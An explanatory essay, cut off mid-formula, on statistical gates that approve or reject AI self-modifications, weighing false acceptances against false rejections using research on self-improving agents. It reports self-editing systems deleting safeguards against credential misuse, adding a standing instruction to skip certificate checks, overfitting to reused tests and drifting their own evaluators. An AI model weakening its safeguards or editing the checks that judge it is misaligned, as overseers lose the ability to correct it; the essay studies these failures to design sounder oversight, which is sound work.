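# When caution in approving AI self-modifications costs more than it saves

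## How an AI's changes to itself are approved, and the two ways to be wrong

Some AI systems can change parts of themselves. A program built around a large language model may rewrite its instructions, add a tool, store notes for later use, edit its own code or help to retrain the underlying model. A change that the system proposed or produced is called a self-modification. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement when the system can also revise how it looks for improvements. Each change has to be accepted or rejected, for example by an automatic test, a release committee or one engineer reading the code. A lax rule lets damaging changes through, while a strict one rejects good changes and takes time. Over hundreds of decisions, the lost improvements and delays can outweigh the damage that a strict rule prevents.

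AI companies already face this choice in their own work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries to estimate how much of its research and development AI carries out. Claude led 26% of that work in August and ran none of it fully on its own, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. AI "leads" work when a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work. The share Claude led in February was under 1%, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

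The figure needs some care because Claude models rated the tasks, about 15,000 of them drawn from Anthropic's internal records, and because the work covered is much broader than self-modification in the strict sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as well as research, and much of that never involves a changed version competing with the current one. Still, when an AI does most of the work and a person supervises, much of the person's remaining work is approval, and the share of work done this way rose from almost nothing to a quarter in half a year.

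### The loop, and one edit that went through it

The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improvement into four stages: diagnosing a weakness, generating a revision, evaluating it and putting it into use. Human approval can remain part of the process. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) built a small version that changes only the layer around the language model, which engineers call a harness: the instructions, stored memories, checking steps and rules for choosing background text.

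In each round, the version now in use, called the incumbent, works through some tasks. A second language model, the proposer, reads a summary of the failures and suggests changed versions, called candidates. The gate is whatever rule, test or person decides whether to accept a candidate, and it compares the candidate with the incumbent on the same test tasks. If the candidate passes, it becomes the incumbent for the next round; otherwise the old version stays.

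The simplest approval rule accepts any new version that scores higher than the current one, however small the margin. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this greedy rule nearly universal among self-editing agents.

One edit from Gao and colleagues' experiments shows what can happen under it. The system was writing programs to solve coding problems, and its score on each problem was the fraction of test cases its program passed. By round 17 of 30, the harness contained an instruction to stop at the first program that the computer could parse. The proposer had seen 21 cases with no code and 27 with wrong answers. It suggested changing one setting so that the system would stop once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem statement. This change looks sensible, and the proposer noted the risk that the first example might be unrepresentative.

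The gate compared the two versions on 40 problems. The candidate did better on four, worse on two and the same on 34. The average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, and the greedy gate accepted the candidate.

The researchers had also set aside 300 held-out tasks, which nobody uses to produce or select candidates. On those, the score fell from 75.07% to 67.00%. One task is to find the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a Martian year of a given length, where every week has five working days and two days off. Its first example is a year of 14 days, exactly two weeks. The incumbent's program passed all five tests. The candidate's program left out the leftover days when calculating the maximum, an error that doesn't affect the answer for a 14-day year, and passed only one.

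### Two errors and how to measure them

The gate had accepted a candidate that was not better than the incumbent, which is a false acceptance. Rejecting a candidate that is better is a false rejection.

| | Candidate is better | Candidate is not better |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate accepts** | Correct: the system improves | False acceptance: needless change if the candidate is merely no better, damage if it is worse |
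| **Gate rejects** | False rejection: the system misses a gain | Correct: the incumbent stays |

ZayxShawn rightly counts the two kinds of false acceptance separately: accepted changes that bring no gain and accepted changes that lower accuracy. The stop-rule edit belongs in both counts.

Both errors arise because a gate tests changes on only a sample of tasks. Of the 40 problems in the example, the 34 ties don't show which version is better, so only six provide evidence. If the versions were equally good, each of the six would be as likely to favour one as the other. Counting only wins and losses, the new version would then win at least four of the six, enough for the greedy gate to act as it did, about 34% of the time by luck alone.

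A statistical gate limits the probability of accepting a candidate that is not better. This limit, called the significance level, is fixed in advance and is commonly 5%, as in *PACE*. With only six informative problems, a gate at that level must require six wins out of six, because five or more wins would happen by chance 11% of the time. Such a gate would have rejected the stop-rule edit.

It would also refuse nearly everything else. A candidate that really is better, and wins two out of every three problems on which the versions differ, would win six out of six only about 9% of the time. That 9% is the gate's power, the probability that it accepts a candidate that really is better. The other 91% is false rejection. If the test were ten times as long, so that 60 problems separated the versions, the gate could accept at 37 wins and keep its 5% ceiling, and its power against the same candidate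 would rise to a little over 80%. A gate's power can't be determined from its significance level alone. ZayxShawn states explicitly that the guarantee in *PACE* covers false acceptance and leaves power uncontrolled.

### Three different things called caution

People who ask for a more cautious approval process may want stronger evidence, a longer wait, or a narrower range of permitted changes. These have different drawbacks, and an argument against one often doesn't apply to the others.

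Demanding stronger evidence means requiring a lower significance level or a larger winning margin. If the test stays the same size, this leads to more false rejections, and the arithmetic above suggests how common they can be when the test is small.

Waiting longer means running more test tasks, or watching a candidate in limited use before adopting it everywhere. Done well, this reduces false rejections without allowing more false acceptances, as happened when the test grew tenfold. But it takes computing power and staff time, and it leaves users with the worse version for longer. It also has diminishing returns. ZayxShawn points out that a test whose size is fixed in advance misses small gains if it is too short and wastes evaluations if it is too long.

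Limiting the kinds of change allowed works without any test. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the proposer can choose only from a list of 20 operations on four parts of the harness, can apply only one at a time, and cannot change the format of the answers. Such limits can prevent harms that would not show up in any test score. However, they can also exclude good changes, and these are hard to count because they never become candidates and so are never recorded as false rejections. Gao and colleagues' measure of missed improvements includes only candidates that reached the gate in its denominator.

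A company that freezes some category of change for three months while it collects more data is using all of these kinds of caution at once, so critics and defenders of the freeze can easily end up arguing about different ones. For example, a finding that very strict significance levels stall improvement is not a reason to let a system edit the software that monitors it.

### Why a sequence differs from a single decision

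Later versions of an AI inherit the changes approved in earlier ones. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one agent rewrites another. Some of the benchmark tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, so the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

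Rejections also affect later proposals, which cannot build on a gain that the gate rejected, but the final result is not always worse. In one run on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, Gao and colleagues had planted a bad instruction in the starting version, telling it to answer with the first article title shown and ignore the rest. An early candidate, which proposed splitting some questions into sub-questions but left the bad instruction in place, was still an improvement. A stricter setting of the gate rejected it and a looser setting accepted it. Under the stricter setting, the system later found a larger gain and finished at 47.22%, against 43.95% under the looser one. This is a single run, so it shows only that a false rejection may not be a loss over the whole sequence.

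Testing more candidates also makes it more likely that one is accepted by luck. Suppose a gate at the 5% level tests 30 candidates, none better than the incumbent, and each independently has the full 5% chance of being accepted. The gate will accept 1.5 of them on average, and there is about a 79% chance that it accepts at least one. A greedy gate with the odds in the coding example would accept around ten. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes another statistical gate, describes such survivors as "lucky rather than better".

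Reusing the same test tasks creates a separate problem, because candidates can come to fit those particular tasks. Gao and colleagues deliberately caused this by using the same 20 questions to suggest changes and to judge them, with a greedy gate. Over ten rounds, the score on those questions rose by as much as 24.44 percentage points. On 100 other questions, the gain peaked at 5.06 points after the first round and had become a loss of 2.15 points by the tenth.

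In one accepted change, the system stored a question about a Lady Gaga remix album with its correct answer, so the answer was available when the question came up again. But when the system got a new question about the debut album of a South Korean boy group, it retrieved the stored case because both questions contained the word "album". This changed which background paragraphs it chose, and it left out one it needed. Across the 100 test questions, the change made 13 results worse and none better.

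ZayxShawn thinks a bigger test set only delays the problem. Using new tasks in each round would solve it, but an agent working on its own rarely has a steady supply of new questions with known answers.

### Rejecting everything

Refusing a change means continuing to use the current version, faults included, so a gate that refuses every change is not a safe default, even though it makes no false acceptances. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, every run began from a version with planted weaknesses. One very strict gate never accepted an update, and after 30 rounds the system had improved by 0.00 points and still had all of those weaknesses. Any safety measure that counts only the bad changes a gate accepts will give a perfect score to a system that never changes.

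Planted faults do make refusal look worse than it might for a mature system with few obvious defects left. Refusing everything is also sometimes right. ZayxShawn tested a case in which no large improvement was available and most of what a greedy gate accepted was noise. The point at which refusing everything becomes the better choice depends on how many of the proposed changes are harmful, how much a good one helps and a harmful one hurts, and how much effort it takes to tell them apart.

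## The break-even point for one change and for a long sequence

A short calculation shows when a gate is worth having and how strict to make it.

Suppose that a share h of candidates are harmful and all the others are improvements. Adopting an improvement gains b, and adopting a harmful candidate loses c, in the same units. The gate passes a share a of the harmful candidates and blocks a share r of the good ones, and testing and delay cost k per candidate. A developer who accepts everything gains, on average per candidate,

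(1 − h)·b − h·c.

With the gate, the average is

(1 − h)·(1 − r)·b − h·a·c − k.

The gate is therefore worse than accepting everything when

h·c·(1 − a) < (1 − h)·b·r + k.

The left side is the harm the gate prevents. The right side is the value of the improvements it blocks, plus the cost of running it.

More often, the choice is whether to tighten a gate that already exists. Tightening lowers a and raises r. Ignoring testing costs, it pays only when

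c/b > (1 − h)/h × (rise in r)/(fall in a).

Suppose 30% of candidate changes are harmful (h = 0.3) and each good change brings a gain of b = 1. A tighter test cuts the share of harmful changes accepted, a, from 0.20 to 0.05, but raises the share of good changes rejected, r, from 0.10 to 0.60. If each accepted harmful change does damage c, the tighter test prevents 0.3 × 0.15 × c = 0.045c of harm per candidate and gives up 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of gain. It is worth using only if c exceeds about 7.8, or nearly eight times the gain from a good change. If running the tighter test also uses up an extra 0.1 of value per candidate, the threshold rises to 10.

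The same numbers give the best policy for each size of loss:

| Loss from a harmful change (gain from a good one = 1) | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Accept everything |
| 0.3 to 7.8 | Looser gate |
| 7.8 to 18.7 | Tighter gate |
| Above 18.7 | Refuse everything |

The tighter gate beats having no gate once c passes about 1.5. So when c is between 1.5 and 7.8, a company could correctly show that its tighter gate is better than no gate, even though a looser gate would be better still.

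The result depends heavily on the quality of the proposals. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that after the first rewrite of a short instruction, only 4% to 39% of a language model's further rewrites improved on the current version. If 80% of candidates are harmful instead of 30%, the tighter gate in the example is the better choice once c exceeds 0.83. This is a good reason to use stricter gates on mature systems, where the easy improvements have already been made.

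Each further increase in strictness also tends to sacrifice more benefit than the last. So, Liu and Long (2026) measured this in *Masked Erosion*. They gave an agent four overlapping written safeguards against using other people's login details, then proposed deleting the safeguards one at a time. They also measured how often each gate passed an edit that raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points.

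| Gate | Accepts deleting a safeguard while another still works | Accepts the real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 63% | 96% |
| Significance test, 20% level | 17% | 54% |
| Significance test, 5% level | 5% (2 of 42) | 8% |

If we count those deletions as the harmful changes and set h to 0.3 again, moving from the greedy gate to the 20% test is worthwhile when c is more than about twice b. Moving from the 20% test to the 5% test is worthwhile only when c is more than about nine times b, because this step blocks slightly more additional improvements than the first step and stops far fewer additional deletions.

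### How large a measured gain to require

Real changes help or harm by different amounts, and a gate has only a noisy measurement of each. Hu and Tang apply a standard rule from Bayesian statistics, which combines the measurement with what is already known about the proposer's candidates. Suppose the candidates' true effects follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the measurement error has standard deviation e. If a candidate's measured gain is x, the best estimate of its true gain is

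μ + s²/(s² + e²) × (x − μ).

This pulls the measurement towards the average candidate, and the noisier the test, the harder it pulls. The estimate is positive when x is greater than

−μe²/s².

Adopting a candidate only if it scores above this threshold gives the largest expected improvement from a single round. The threshold is high when most candidates do harm, when they differ little from each other, or when the test is noisy.

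A conventional significance test does not use μ or s. At the 5% level, a one-sided test requires a measured gain of 1.645 times e, whatever the proposer's record. With an error of 3 points, that is 4.9 points for both proposers below. The last three rows follow from the same bell-curve model.

| | Poor proposer (μ = −2, s = 2) | Better proposer (μ = −0.5, s = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that really help | 16% | 45% |
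| Bayes threshold | 4.5 points | 0.28 points |
| Threshold of the 5% test | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Average gain per candidate, greedy gate | −0.20 points | 1.04 points |
| Average gain per candidate, Bayes threshold | 0.016 points | 1.04 points |
| Average gain per candidate, 5% test | 0.015 points | 0.64 points |

The 5% test is almost exactly right for the poor proposer, and a greedy gate would make that system steadily worse. With the better proposer, the 5% test gives up nearly 40% of the available improvement, and the greedy gate is almost exactly right. Whether the 5% level is too strict therefore depends on the proposer.

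The rule accounts for only the next round, and it assumes that μ and s are known and that the errors are independent. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a version of it did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

Online companies face the same calculation when they run an A/B test, which tries out a change on some of their users. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) derives the same threshold and applies it to past tests at Netflix. It expresses the threshold as a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the change does nothing. For one Netflix programme, ignoring the cost of launching changes, the best cutoff was closer to 0.5 than to the usual 0.05. In the paper's simulations, the 0.05 rule could miss nearly 80% of the available return, depending on the number of ideas and users. It became the best rule only if launching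 each change cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers, or if the company weighted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, calculates how averse to losses a regulator must be to justify a 5% test, if the regulator guards against the worst case and assumes nothing about how common bad proposals are. If the regulator only counts errors, a false acceptance must be 19 times as bad as a false rejection. But adopting something slightly worse does little damage, so it makes more sense to weigh errors by size, which raises the required ratio to 102. A regulator who minds losses three times as much as gains should use a 34% test.

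The table shows that a 5% test can be right without any special dislike of losses if the proposals are bad enough, even though those ratios look extreme. Tetenov defends strict tests differently, arguing that they improve the proposals. A drug company that knows its product is useless won't pay for a trial that is very likely to fail. To deter such companies, the regulator must keep the false acceptance rate below the cost of a trial divided by the profit from approval. This argument needs a proposer that knows the candidate's quality and pays for the test. If a developer pays to test a language model's suggested edits, the model loses nothing when one fails, so a strict gate probably won't improve its suggestions in this way.

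### Errors that fade, persist or grow

Later versions inherit accepted changes, so the loss from a bad one doesn't stop at the round in which the gate accepts it. Suppose the error costs 1 in that round, and the cost in each later round is λ times the cost in the round before. After n rounds, the total is

1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹.

If λ is 0.9, the error fades and the total loss never exceeds 10. If λ is 1, the error persists and the total is 50 after 50 rounds. If λ is 1.1, the error grows and the total is about 1,164 after 50 rounds.

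An error fades when later edits repair it or when someone notices it and restores an earlier version. It can grow when later changes build on it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of an inaccurate summary that becomes the basis for reusable skills, whose apparent success then reinforces the mistake. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows theoretically that agents that choose their actions slightly imperfectly may lose performance and alignment exponentially over time if they can modify themselves, though not every such agent will do this badly. Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs do not deteriorate in the same way.

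Improvements can compound too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they weaken. Burtsev also finds that once research moves quickly, the length of the development cycle limits how fast improvements can compound. The delay included in k then does more harm.

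Compounding by itself favours neither caution nor speed. If the two gates in the first example each review 200 candidates, the looser gate accepts on average 126 good changes and 12 harmful ones, and the tighter gate accepts 56 and 3. If each good change raises performance by 1% and each harmful one lowers it by 1%, the system behind the looser gate ends at about 3.1 times its starting level and the other at 1.7 times. For the two to finish level, each harmful change would have to lower performance by about 7.4%, or 7.4 times the gain from a good one, which is close to the ratio of 7.8 for a single decision. Compounding therefore hardly moves the break-even point, but it greatly increases the performance lost by choosing the wrong gate.

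The break-even point does move when one kind of error lasts longer than the other. With the same two gates, a harmful change and a missed improvement might each cause a loss of 1 in the first round. If the loss from the missed improvement stays the same for all 50 rounds while the harm fades at λ = 0.9, the totals are 50 for the missed improvement and 10 for the harm. The loss ratio is then 0.2, and the best policy in the first table is to accept everything. If the harm instead grows at λ = 1.1, the ratio is about 23, and the best policy is to refuse everything. The candidates and tests are the same in both cases, so the best policy changes only because the harm grows instead of fading.

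A missed improvement is lost for good only if nobody proposes it again. Suppose a good candidate is proposed again every round and tested on new tasks each time. The tighter gate, which blocks 60% of good candidates, then rejects it an average of 1.5 times before accepting it, compared with 0.11 times for the looser gate. The tighter gate therefore adds about 1.4 rounds of delay, which is far less than losing the improvement for 50 rounds.

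Harmful candidates can also be resubmitted, and each attempt gives them another chance to pass by luck. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) discusses this using data from eBay, where teams modify rejected features and test them again. For a single test, the paper's analysis suggests that a p-value cutoff of 0.05 is "much too conservative" and that one near 0.45 would be better. Dividing 0.45 among nine versions of a feature gives each a cutoff of 0.05. The paper calls this calculation unsatisfactory because a team testing the ninth version should also use the results of the first eight. Still, the calculation suggests that a cutoff too strict for one attempt may be reasonable for a proposer that keeps trying.

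Whether caution does more harm than good depends largely on which error the developer can correct later. When the developer can restore the old version quickly and completely, but good ideas are rarely proposed again, false rejection does more harm than false acceptance. The reverse is true when good ideas are proposed again every week but a bad change destroys data or passes a bad habit on to later versions.

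The extreme case is ruin, a loss that no later round can repair. With a 0.1% chance of ruin per step, the chance of surviving 200 steps is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. Halving the risk to 0.05% per step raises survival to about 90%. If ruin leaves nothing, that reduction is worthwhile even if the system loses a little under a tenth of the value it would otherwise reach. Over an endless sequence, a constant risk per step makes ruin certain, so *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) requires the error probabilities to add up to a finite total.

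### Allowing a change while monitoring it

People arguing about AI regulation often set a precautionary principle against an innovation principle. The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under that version, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures just because the science is uncertain. European industry groups have promoted the innovation principle since 2013, asking policymakers to assess how their rules affect innovation.

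Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible because both amount to counting the harm from approving something bad and the benefit lost by rejecting something good. Kaivanto derives both from signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a noisy reading contains a signal. The paper is about regulators and whole technologies, but the same model applies to a gate that approves or rejects a proposed AI self-modification.

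In the model, each change gets a risk score. Harmless changes score 0 on average and harmful ones score d′, and both kinds vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. A larger d′ means a test that separates them better. The decision-maker blocks everything that scores above a cutoff. At the best cutoff, the probability of that exact score for a harmful change, divided by its probability for a harmless one, is

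(1 − h)·b/(h·c).

This is the condition for tightening a gate again, applied to a very small movement of the cutoff. With h = 0.3 and b = 1, the best cutoffs have these results:

| Quality of the test | c = 1 | c = 7.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor (d′ = 0.2) | Allows practically everything | Blocks practically everything |
| Moderate (d′ = 1) | Blocks 9% of good changes, passes 64% of harmful ones | Blocks 76% of good changes, passes 4% of harmful ones |
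| Good (d′ = 2) | Blocks 8% of good changes, passes 28% of harmful ones | Blocks 35% of good changes, passes 5% of harmful ones |

When the test is very poor, the best rule ignores it. The decision then depends only on whether h·c exceeds (1 − h)·b, which here means whether c exceeds 2.3. Kaivanto uses this to explain why people polarise over AI. Someone who doesn't trust the science of AI risk in effect sets d′ to zero, and then a small disagreement about costs is enough to separate people who want to ban a technology from people who want no restrictions.

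At c = 7.8, improving the test's d′ from 1 to 2 lets the gate accept 65% of good changes instead of 24%, with almost the same protection against harmful ones. A developer who thinks a gate is too strict may gain more by improving the test than by arguing about the cutoff.

Kaivanto divides the possible answers into three zones. In the red zone, the best cutoff is so low that almost any result would lead to blocking, so there is no point in waiting for more evidence before intervening. In the green zone, the best cutoff is so high that almost any result would lead to approval. In the amber zone between them, evidence can still change the decision, and the best policy is to "wait and monitor". Regulatory sandboxes apply this policy through supervised trials of new products, usually lasting about six months, in which the regulator limits how widely a firm can use the product.

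A limited trial also reduces the loss from approving a bad change. In the first table, refusing everything was the best policy when that loss was 20. If a trial exposes only one user in ten and the developer stops it when something goes wrong, the loss falls to 2 and the looser gate becomes the best choice. The gain during the trial is smaller too, but a successful change can later reach everyone. The trial also produces better evidence, which raises d′. How long the trial should last depends on the value of waiting for information.

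This option works only if the harm appears during the trial and stopping the trial stops the harm. If a change makes an agent leak a password, ending the trial doesn't make the password secret again. Kaivanto also doubts that sandboxes suit general-purpose AI models, because their possible uses are too open-ended for anyone to list the losses in advance. A trial suits a change to one tool in a narrow coding agent much better than it suits a retrained model that millions of people will use for all kinds of tasks.

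### When nobody knows the numbers

A developer may not have the values these formulas require, but a rough guess is sometimes enough. In the first example, the looser gate is best for any c from 0.3 to 7.8, so an estimate of 2 could be too low by a factor of three without changing the decision.

Some errors are larger than that. In one run by So and colleagues, a gate that checked for harmful behaviour accepted three deletions of safeguards in a row. The final version misused credentials in 2.5% of cases with the language model used during the run, and in 57.5% with a weaker model and the same instructions. The loss from deleting a safeguard depended on which model someone would later run, and no test of the system at the time of each decision could measure that.

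The share of harmful changes that a gate lets through is also hard to measure. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) calculates that showing a false acceptance rate of 5% or less takes about 59 separate tasks where the right answer is to reject, with no mistakes. Repeating the same task doesn't help much, because a checker that gets a task wrong tends to get it wrong again. By the same arithmetic, showing a rate of 0.1% or less would take about 3,000 tasks. A 0.1% chance of ruin per step leaves only an 82% chance of surviving 200 steps, so a per-step risk that is serious over a long sequence can be far too small for an ordinary test set to detect.

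It is harder to judge whether to accept changes when the possible loss is enormous but very unlikely. Suppose a good change gains 1 unit and a catastrophe loses ten million. If one candidate in a million causes a catastrophe, the expected loss is 10 units per candidate, and refusing all of them is right. If one in a hundred million does, the expected loss is 0.1 units, and accepting them may be right. We couldn't distinguish these two cases using any realistic record of past changes.

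Kaivanto finds problems with two common ways around this. One is to treat some losses as infinite, so that no benefit can justify any risk of them. This means always blocking, whatever the evidence, and people who feel as strongly about the benefits of innovation can just as easily treat losing those benefits as infinitely bad and always approve. The other is to ignore any risk below some fixed probability. But no single threshold suits every case, because whether a probability is low enough to ignore depends on the size of the loss and the quality of the test.

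Under the tightening condition, if a stricter test doesn't catch any more of the catastrophic changes, it isn't worthwhile however large c is, because r rises while a stays the same. For example, requiring a bigger gain on a coding benchmark before accepting an edit gives little protection against an edit that disables a safeguard the benchmark doesn't test. Forbidding edits to that safeguard gives much more protection.

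Finally, an accepted change may alter the standard people or programs use to judge later ones, whereas the formulas assume that b and c mean the same thing in every round. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns of evaluator drift, in which a system revises its evaluator using outputs that the same evaluator selected earlier, and so reinforces its blind spots. Losses may then be recorded as gains, so that nobody sees a reason to undo the changes behind them, and an error that would have faded persists or grows.

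One answer is to stop the system from changing its own gate. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a design in which the part that proposes changes cannot edit the criteria for accepting them, and only verified correct answers count, not the model's own confidence. A small model still improved from 20% to 70% accuracy on held-out tasks under this gate, so a fixed gate doesn't rule out large gains. But it keeps any blind spots it started with until someone outside the loop finds and fixes them. A proposal to change the gate itself should therefore face a much stricter rule than its measured gain would suggest, because accepting a bad one damages the means of correcting every later mistake.

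## What a limit on total error does to improvement

The strictest gate would require a mathematical proof that a change is an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a system, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It starts with axioms that describe its own program, its surroundings and its goal. One part of the program acts while another searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself when it finds a proof that switching to a new program now has a higher expected value than keeping the old one and continuing to search for something better. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including its proof search.

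If the axioms are true, this gate never makes a false acceptance. It also rejects every good change whose benefit it cannot prove, which for today's AI systems is nearly all of them. The hard part is describing a complex learning system accurately enough to prove anything useful about it. Uncertainty is not the obstacle, as Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, since the axioms can include probabilities.

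### Approving a successor by proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, found a problem that would remain even if proofs were easy to find. Suppose an agent acts only when its proof system, T, proves that the action serves its goal, and it is considering replacing itself with a more capable agent that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because an agent that could work them all out would not need the successor. It has to argue in general terms that the successor will do only what T proves to be good, that whatever T proves is true, and therefore that whatever the successor does will be good.

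The general argument fails because T can't prove that whatever it proves is true. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S. So T can confirm that its proofs are reliable only for statements it can already prove. If it could prove that all its proofs are reliable, it could prove everything, including falsehoods. The agent therefore can't use the general argument even for a successor that reasons exactly as it does. If the successor would be better, this is a false rejection, and extra computing time doesn't help. The agent can still approve changes that it can check directly, such as a faster sorting routine.

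An agent whose axioms include the statement that proofs in a formal system T are reliable can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can only approve something weaker than T, so each generation can prove less than the one before. An agent that starts with a hundred layers of such axioms runs out after a hundred replacements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed technical ways to avoid this loss for simplified agents, but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should approve its successors.

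Later work made partial progress. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) described the opposite failure, in which an agent trusts its successors too easily and puts off an important task forever, because at every step it can prove that a successor will do it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) replaced proof with a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, in the long run, comes to trust its own later judgements. The method is far too slow to use in practice, and it does not choose actions or successors.

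The obstacle arises because the agent has to rely on the successor's judgement. If every new version must pass a separate test that no version can edit, nobody has to prove anything about how the successor reasons, but the test can be wrong.

### A limit on the chance of even one mistake

Wu and colleagues build a gate of this kind, the Statistical Gödel Machine, in which a statistical test replaces the proof. The user sets an error budget, which limits the total probability of false acceptance across all decisions. With a budget of 5%, the chance of accepting even one candidate that is equal to or worse than the current system is at most 5%, however long the system runs.

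The gate divides the budget among its tests. Under one of the rules in the paper, the test numbered k gets the significance level

α_k = 0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), and in the sum nearly everything cancels. The proof that the budget holds is short:

1. Before each test, the gate fixes the candidate, the incumbent and the level α_k.
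2. If the candidate is not better, the test accepts it with probability at most α_k, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
3. So the probability of a false acceptance at test k is at most α_k.
4. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and here the sum is at most 5%.

The last step doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters because each candidate depends on what the gate accepted before. If every test uses the same measure of performance, there is at least a 95% probability that every accepted change raises the system's true score. However, the gate may not accept any changes.

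Each test uses up part of the total error allowed, even if the candidate fails, so later candidates face a much stricter test than earlier ones. Wu and colleagues calculate how much this disadvantages a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons with the incumbent and loses 45%, an average gain of 0.10 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The gate can use at most 512 comparisons.

| Test | Significance level | Power of the paper's test | Highest power any test could have |
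|---|---|---|---|
| One test, no shared budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| First attempt | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Second attempt | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Tenth attempt | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth attempt | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The paper's test is weak at detecting a gain this small, as the last column shows. But even the best possible test would miss this improvement about 85% of the time on the tenth attempt.

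Tightening the gate from the 5% level to the tenth attempt's level blocks another 24 in every 100 good candidates and stops at most another 5 in every 100 harmful ones. If 30% of candidates are harmful, this is worthwhile only if the loss from a harmful change is at least 11 times the gain from a good one.

A larger test can make up for a stricter level. By a formula in the paper, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 1,800 comparisons to have 80% power against this candidate. It needs about 3,300 at the tenth attempt's level and about 5,800 at the thousandth's. The thousandth test therefore needs only about three times as much evidence as the single 5% test, although its level is a million times lower. When test tasks are easy to obtain, an error budget mostly adds computing time. It makes the developer miss improvements when the number of tasks is fixed or the gains are small, because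 a gain of 0.01 needs a hundred times as many comparisons as a gain of 0.10.

### Running out of budget

With a small test, the remaining error budget can become too small for any result to pass. In the coding example from Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two versions got different results on only six problems. Winning all six would happen by luck 1.6% of the time, which meets the first attempt's level of 2.5% but not the second's 0.83%. From the second attempt onwards, even a perfect result on six such problems could not get a candidate accepted. With ten such problems, a perfect result would be enough through the sixth attempt.

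Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each test uses at most a fixed number of fresh win-or-lose comparisons, and the tests' error levels add up to a finite total, the gate will accept only finitely many changes, even in an endless run. The proof doesn't usefully show when the acceptances stop. For 512 comparisons per test, its upper limit on the expected number of acceptances is 2⁵¹² times that total. The proof doesn't apply to a gate whose tests keep growing.

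Starting a new error budget when the old one runs out lets the system accept modifications again, but the original limit on total error no longer holds. After ten budgets of 5% each, the upper limit on the chance of at least one false acceptance is 50%.

### A ceiling on safe changes

Scrivens asks whether a gate that sorts changes by test results can keep accepting safe ones forever while the total risk stays limited. The theory classifies each change as safe or unsafe, not as better or worse. The probability of accepting an unsafe change at step n is δₙ, and these probabilities must add up to a finite total. The probabilities of accepting a safe change must add up to infinity, because otherwise the gate eventually stops accepting changes.

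These conditions conflict when safe and unsafe candidates can produce the same test results. Every result the gate accepts is then one that some unsafe candidates also produce, so the gate can lower δₙ only by accepting fewer results, and it loses safe candidates as it does so. Scrivens shows that

probability of accepting a safe candidate ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where β is less than 1, and C and β depend on how far the two kinds of result overlap. For two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, C can be 2.72 and β can be 2/3. Cutting the false acceptance rate by a factor of 1,000 then lowers the limit on true acceptances by a factor of 100.

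If δₙ shrinks as 1/n², the limit on the chance of accepting a safe candidate shrinks as 1/n^(4/3), so its sum is also finite. A similar argument works whenever δₙ shrinks as 1/nᵖ with p > 1, as it does in Wu and colleagues' budget rule. With a 5% budget and a separation of one standard deviation, their rule would accept fewer than one safe candidate on average over an endless run, even if every candidate were safe.

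For a limited number of candidates, N, and a total B for the false acceptance rates, Scrivens calculates the exact ceiling:

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

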